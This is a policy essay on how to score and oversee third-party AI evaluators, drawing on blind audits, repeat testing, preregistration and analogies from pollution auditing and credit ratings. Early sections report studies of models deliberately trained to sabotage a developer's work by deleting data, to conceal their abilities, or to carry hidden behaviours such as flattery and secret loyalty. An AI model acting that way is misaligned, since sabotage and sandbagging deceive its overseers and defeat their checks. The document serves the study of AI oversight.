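*Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026) describes a blind test of this kind at Anthropic. The team prepared five variants of Claude Sonnet 4.5, two of them benign and three that would sometimes sabotage Anthropic's own work, for example by deleting data. An automated auditor produced about 2,100 test conversations, and a human researcher then had two hours to work out which models were saboteurs.

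The researcher classified all five models correctly, which coin tosses would do about 3% of the time. The researcher put the chance of sabotage above 97% for each saboteur and below 50% for each benign model.

On its own, the automated auditor exposed only one of the three saboteurs. It had recorded clear examples of sabotage by the other two, but these were lost when it combined thousands of conversations into a summary and average scores. An evaluator that relied on such summaries would have missed both.

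The result shows that this audit can catch obvious sabotage. The saboteurs had no training in hiding their behaviour, and the human auditor was an Anthropic researcher who does the same job in the company's real audits. Evaluators did worse in a harder blind exercise. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) reports that evaluators looking for models that concealed their abilities classified one of five models correctly, then two of five with more access. Their errors included both misses and false alarms.

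*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) released a larger test set of 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattery or secret loyalty to a country. An automated investigator examined each model 16 times and could make ten guesses per attempt. Its guesses included the right answer 35.5% of the time with ordinary chat and 58% with the best additional tool. Success varied greatly with how the researchers had planted the behaviour, so anyone scoring competing evaluators would have to give them the same models or equally difficult ones.

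Published sets also become less useful for scoring, because evaluators can practise on them. A scorer would need new models, kept secret until after the test. Ideally, evaluators would not know they were being tested, since they might take more care than usual if they knew. A developer could arrange this by supplying an altered copy of its own model during a routine evaluation, but the scorer would have to prevent the false result from reaching customers.

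### Repeat tests, test plans and accreditation

A blind repeat test checks an evaluator's real work by giving a second evaluator the same model version, access and test conditions, but not the first result. *Frontier AI Auditing* proposes repeat audits of this kind to inspect auditors, and suggests measuring how often auditors reach similar conclusions from the same evidence.

The evaluator should not know in advance which results the scorer will check. Suppose an evaluator does a quarter of its evaluations carelessly and the scorer repeats a random fifth of them all. Each evaluation then has a 5% chance of being both careless and checked. Over 20 evaluations, the scorer has a 64% chance of checking at least one careless result.

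An AI evaluation is easier to check by repeating it than a factory or food inspection, because a stored copy of the weights does not change between tests. Repeating an automated test can also be fairly cheap, though repeating one that relies on human experts may cost as much as the original. But if the second evaluator uses the same poor method as the first, both will reach the same wrong result.

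Alalawi and colleagues suggest that governments have evaluators preregister their experiments, then explain afterward how they dealt with anything unexpected. This would help evaluators show that they were likely to find early signs of danger if any existed.

Preregistration helps because readers need to know how many tests an evaluator tried. If ten independent tests each have a 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one false alarm is about 40%. An evaluator that published only the alarming result would make the evidence look much stronger than it was. An evaluator that wanted to please its client could leave the alarming result out.

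To keep the questions secret from the developer, an evaluator could place a digest of its plan in the registry's transparency log and publish the plan later. If no results followed within several months, customers would ask why. The evaluator should still be free to explore, as long as it labels those findings as unplanned. *Frontier AI Auditing* describes loosely structured attempts to break a system as essential for finding new weaknesses.

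Accreditation sets a minimum standard before an evaluator has any track record. *Frontier AI Auditing* recommends several levels of certification, with separate endorsements for specialties such as biosecurity, and the power to revoke credentials. A degree or a written exam would show what an evaluator's staff know, but a proficiency test would show what they can do. Medical and environmental laboratories already take such tests, in which an organiser sends every laboratory the same sample and compares the answers. A common measure is

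z = (reported value − accepted value) / standard deviation

where the standard deviation is the normal spread among competent laboratories. Suppose an organiser knows from thousands of runs that a model completes an attack 60% of the time, and competent evaluators' estimates usually vary by 5 points. An evaluator that reports 45% has a z-score of −3, which laboratory schemes would normally treat as a failure.

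### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

None of this guarantees that evaluators will be honest if the companies they test choose and pay them. The best evidence on this problem is a randomised trial in India, reported in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013).

Since 1996, highly polluting plants in the state of Gujarat have had to hire a private auditor each year to measure their emissions. As safeguards, the regulator recertified audit teams every two years, limited each team to 15 plants a year, and could strip auditors of their certification for false reports. Even so, plants could buy a report for as little as 10,000 to 15,000 rupees, less than it cost to take the measurements, and some auditors were apparently making the measurements up.

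The trial covered 473 plants over two years. About half, chosen at random, moved to a new system with four changes:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.

- A central fund paid the auditor a fixed 45,000 rupees. Plants under the old system reported paying an average of about 24,000.

- Engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the auditors' readings.

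- In the second year, auditors earned between 35,000 and 52,500 rupees, depending on how closely their readings matched the repeat measurements.

Under the old system, auditors falsely reported 29% of readings as within the legal limit. The new system cut these false reports by about 80%, to roughly 5% of readings. The plants responded by reducing their emissions by an average of 0.21 standard deviations compared with plants under the old system, and the dirtiest plants made the largest cuts.

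Some audit firms worked under both systems at once, including 15 in the second year. Duflo and colleagues compared each firm's reports under the two systems and found that readings under the new one were 18 percentage points less likely to show compliance. A single reputation score for such a firm would have averaged two different kinds of behaviour. An AI registry should therefore break down each evaluator's record by who paid for the work. It could also publish the fee, because a price below the cost of running the test is a warning sign.

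### What published records would add

The trial does not show that a public track record would have the same effect, because nobody published auditors' scores for customers to use. Duflo and colleagues also introduced the changes as a package, so they could not separate their effects experimentally. They found some non-experimental evidence that the accuracy bonus helped on its own.

| Mechanism | Part of the Gujarat trial? | What a registry could contribute |
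|---|---|---|
| Random assignment of auditors | Yes | A record of who made the assignment |
| Payment from a central fund | Yes | A record of who paid, and how much |
| Repeat measurements | Yes | The exact version and test conditions |
| Bonuses for accuracy | Yes, in the second year | The scores on which to base payment |
| Public scores | No | The scores themselves |

Duflo and colleagues expected the mechanisms to depend on each other. With higher pay alone, auditors could still accept money for a false report. Repeat measurements would have little effect if plants could still choose their auditors, because an auditor could profit from a "reputation for leniency". Random assignment would achieve little if the fee did not cover the cost of the work.

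Public scores could make that last problem worse, because a developer with a weak model could use them to find a lenient evaluator, just as a hospital might use them to find a strict one. Whether scores improve evaluators' behaviour depends on whether customers act on them. If customers refuse models whose evaluators are poorly rated, as they do in the mathematical model, developers have to hire good evaluators. But developers can hire whoever is easiest to satisfy if customers only look for the word "evaluated".

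Credit-rating agencies show that a long public record may not be enough. Investors could compare decades of bond ratings with later defaults, yet the agencies gave top ratings to many mortgage securities that collapsed in the 2008 financial crisis. The companies that issued the securities usually chose and paid the agency. Duflo and colleagues cite a comparison of two agencies that rated the same companies, one paid by issuers and the other by investors. The two agencies' ratings differed more when the issuer-paid agency had more business at stake. They also cite evidence that one agency's monitoring team judged complex debt securities more accurately than its business-oriented ratings team. The difference between the two teams' judgments predicted later downgrades, so the agency's staff had better information than its customers received.

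These studies are observational, and ratings differ from AI evaluations in many ways, but the studies suggest that a good record on familiar products can hide poor work on new ones. An evaluator that has tested chatbots well for years might know little about testing a network of agents, so a registry should keep separate scores for different kinds of risk.

For years, the French company Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP) filled breast implants with cheap industrial silicone instead of the approved medical gel. It hid the evidence before inspections by TÜV Rheinland, the German certification company it had hired to assess its quality system. French officials uncovered the fraud in 2010. In 2017, the EU's highest court ruled that certifiers had no general duty to make surprise visits or test the devices, but they had to act on signs of a problem. The EU's newer rules for medical devices require unannounced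 inspections.

A public score would not have exposed PIP's fraud, because the certifier's record would have looked clean while the fraud remained hidden. An unannounced visit or a test of implants bought from a hospital might have exposed it. The equivalent for an AI service is to use an ordinary customer's account, without telling the provider, to compare the running model with the evaluated one.

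### The evaluators of 2026

The profession that would earn these scores is small. *Frontier AI Auditing* estimated in January 2026 that specialised non-profits and government institutes employed only a few hundred people full-time on frontier AI. AISI had more than 100 technical staff and £66 million a year. METR, a non-profit that tests models' ability to act on their own, had 21 to 50 employees, and Apollo Research had about 15 to 20.

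Governments fund their own institutes, while philanthropists and AI developers provide most of the money for other evaluators. Evaluators also depend on developers for access to models, so a developer that disliked a report could decline to share its next model, even if it had paid nothing for the evaluation.

At the start of 2026, most evaluators could only send requests to a model and read the answers. They rarely had more than a few weeks to test a model before release, and they often had only days. Some found that the developer had changed the model while they were testing it, which made their earlier results useless.

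Some evaluators gained better access that autumn, after several leading developers called for outside evaluators to work inside their companies. In October, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had begun giving a METR team access similar to an employee's, and that METR would publish the results of its risk assessments. Anthropic is also working with SecureBio, which specialises in biological risks, and the consulting firm Accenture.

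AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter signed by more than 100 researchers, practitioners and heads of organisations, sets out how such arrangements should work. Evaluators would keep full editorial control and accept no payment that depends on their findings. Developers could not own or govern the evaluators, or do other significant business with them. A registry's payer field could help readers check for other business between the two, which is a particular concern with large consulting firms that sell many other services.

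In Krywko, *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, the mathematician Maurice Chiodo, who has audited about 30 AI companies, warns that auditors who work inside a company may befriend the staff and find it harder to criticise them. Anthropic's chief executive has said that the company could redact secrets from evaluators' reports but could not remove findings merely because they were unfavourable. The law professor Lilian Edwards expects redactions to become "a political and commercial question". Registries could at least record how much of a report the company removed and whether the evaluator agreed to the removal.

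Government evaluators face political pressure. The US testing centre, formerly CAISI, is now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). According to PBS News' *AP sources* (2026), its officials were recently asked to report informally to a White House office, which raised doubts about its independence. The Next Web reports that the White House had earlier pushed out a newly chosen director after four days. Private evaluators also attract suspicion. *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) describes attacks on some of them for close ties to effective altruism, a philanthropic movement. Records of how well evaluators find deliberately planted flaws would give both critics and defenders something more useful to argue about than an evaluator's personal ties.

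Evaluators probably cannot keep pace. Chiodo argues that an audit team needs an expert for every role on the development team. *Frontier AI Auditing* concluded that the field could not immediately provide the most demanding audits to every developer, but that broad coverage at lower levels was achievable, partly by training academic researchers. Automated auditors could also help, but the Anthropic experiment shows why somebody still has to read the evidence behind a summary.

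Having few potential customers also makes it harder for evaluators to be independent. Other professions often regard a client as a threat to independence once it provides 10% or 15% of an auditor's income. An evaluator needs at least seven clients of similar size to keep each one below 15%. Few companies build frontier models, so many evaluators would need other work or other funding. *Frontier AI Auditing* lists several possible sources of funding, including insurers, a fund run by a regulator, large business customers and a levy on the industry. It does not recommend one, because there is little evidence about which would work best.

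### Regulatory markets and the search for a lenient evaluator

Gillian Hadfield, who co-wrote the 2023 registry plan, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, have proposed a system they call a regulatory market. The government sets the results it wants, such as a maximum rate of serious accidents, and licenses private regulators to achieve them. Each AI developer must buy the services of a licensed regulator but can choose which one. The regulators compete on price and methods, and the government can suspend or withdraw the licence of any regulator that misses the targets.

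The main attraction of private regulators is speed. They can pay higher salaries than governments and replace outdated tests without waiting for a new law. A developer could also switch from a regulator that wasted its time to one that reached equally reliable conclusions at lower cost.

Developers may choose a regulator for its leniency. Hadfield and Clark rely on the government to prevent this by supervising the regulators and revoking licences. But if the government judges regulators by accidents, a lenient one could attract most of the market long before there were enough accidents to prove that it was worse than its rivals. For rare disasters, officials could not wait for that proof. Planted flaws and blind repeat tests would give them earlier grounds for withdrawing a licence.

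Developers can benefit from shopping around even when every evaluator is honest. Suppose each evaluator has an 80% chance of detecting a particular danger, and their errors are independent. A developer that hires one evaluator has a 20% chance of a clean report. If it hires three and publishes only the best result, its chance of a clean report is 1 − 0.8³, or about 49%.

A registry could counter this by requiring the developer and the evaluator to record an engagement before testing starts, and to state later whether the evaluator finished, withdrew or lost the contract. Customers would then see one clean report and two engagements that ended without a report. The rule would fail if developers could hold informal trials first, so it would have to cover any test by an outside evaluator, paid or unpaid.

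Random assignment would more directly prevent developers from shopping for a favorable evaluator, but it requires enough qualified evaluators. If only two can test for a certain biological risk, a developer can win favor with both. As a compromise, developers could choose their main evaluator, and an independent body could assign a second one to repeat a sample of the work.

The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) warns that a badly designed system of this kind could "do more to protect AI companies than people". A licence might have that effect if courts or customers accepted a lenient regulator's approval as proof that a developer had been careful.

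### Publishing and contesting a score

The agency that runs the registry should not also score evaluators if its government has its own evaluator. AISI and the US centre would be among those scored, and officials could hardly judge their own government's evaluator impartially. Developers and evaluators also have obvious conflicts of interest.

*Frontier AI Auditing* proposes a non-profit "auditor of auditors", modelled on the board that oversees the accountants of US public companies. The government would approve its standards, and the body could inspect auditors, fine them and revoke their credentials. To limit capture by the industry or any single government, it would have several sources of funding and many board members from outside AI and auditing, some appointed by different governments. This body would be well placed to publish scores for evaluators. Until legislators create it, philanthropists,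 investors and insurers could pay independent researchers to calculate the scores from public records.

The publisher should release the data and formula with the scores, so that others can check the arithmetic or weigh missed dangers and false alarms differently. A hospital may care most about missed dangers, while a developer deciding whether to delay a release also needs to know how often an evaluator raises false alarms.

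Evaluators also need a fair way to object. *Frontier AI Auditing* would let audited companies correct factual errors, respond to draft conclusions and take unresolved disputes to arbitration, and evaluators could have the same rights. An evaluator might argue that the harm came from a later version of the model, that the risk was outside its scope, or that the repeat test used better tools than existed at the time. The publisher would mark the item "disputed" while a panel that excluded the evaluator's competitors and clients reviewed it. If the evidence included hazardous details, the panel could read it in confidence and publish only its reasons.

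The evaluator's objection and the panel's decision should remain in the record whichever side wins. Each score should also include its margin of error. An evaluator that missed 3 dangers in 40 evaluations has an observed miss rate of 7.5%, but its true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 2% to 20%. An evaluator with 1 miss in 40 would rank higher in a simple table, but nobody could tell from those figures which of the two was better.
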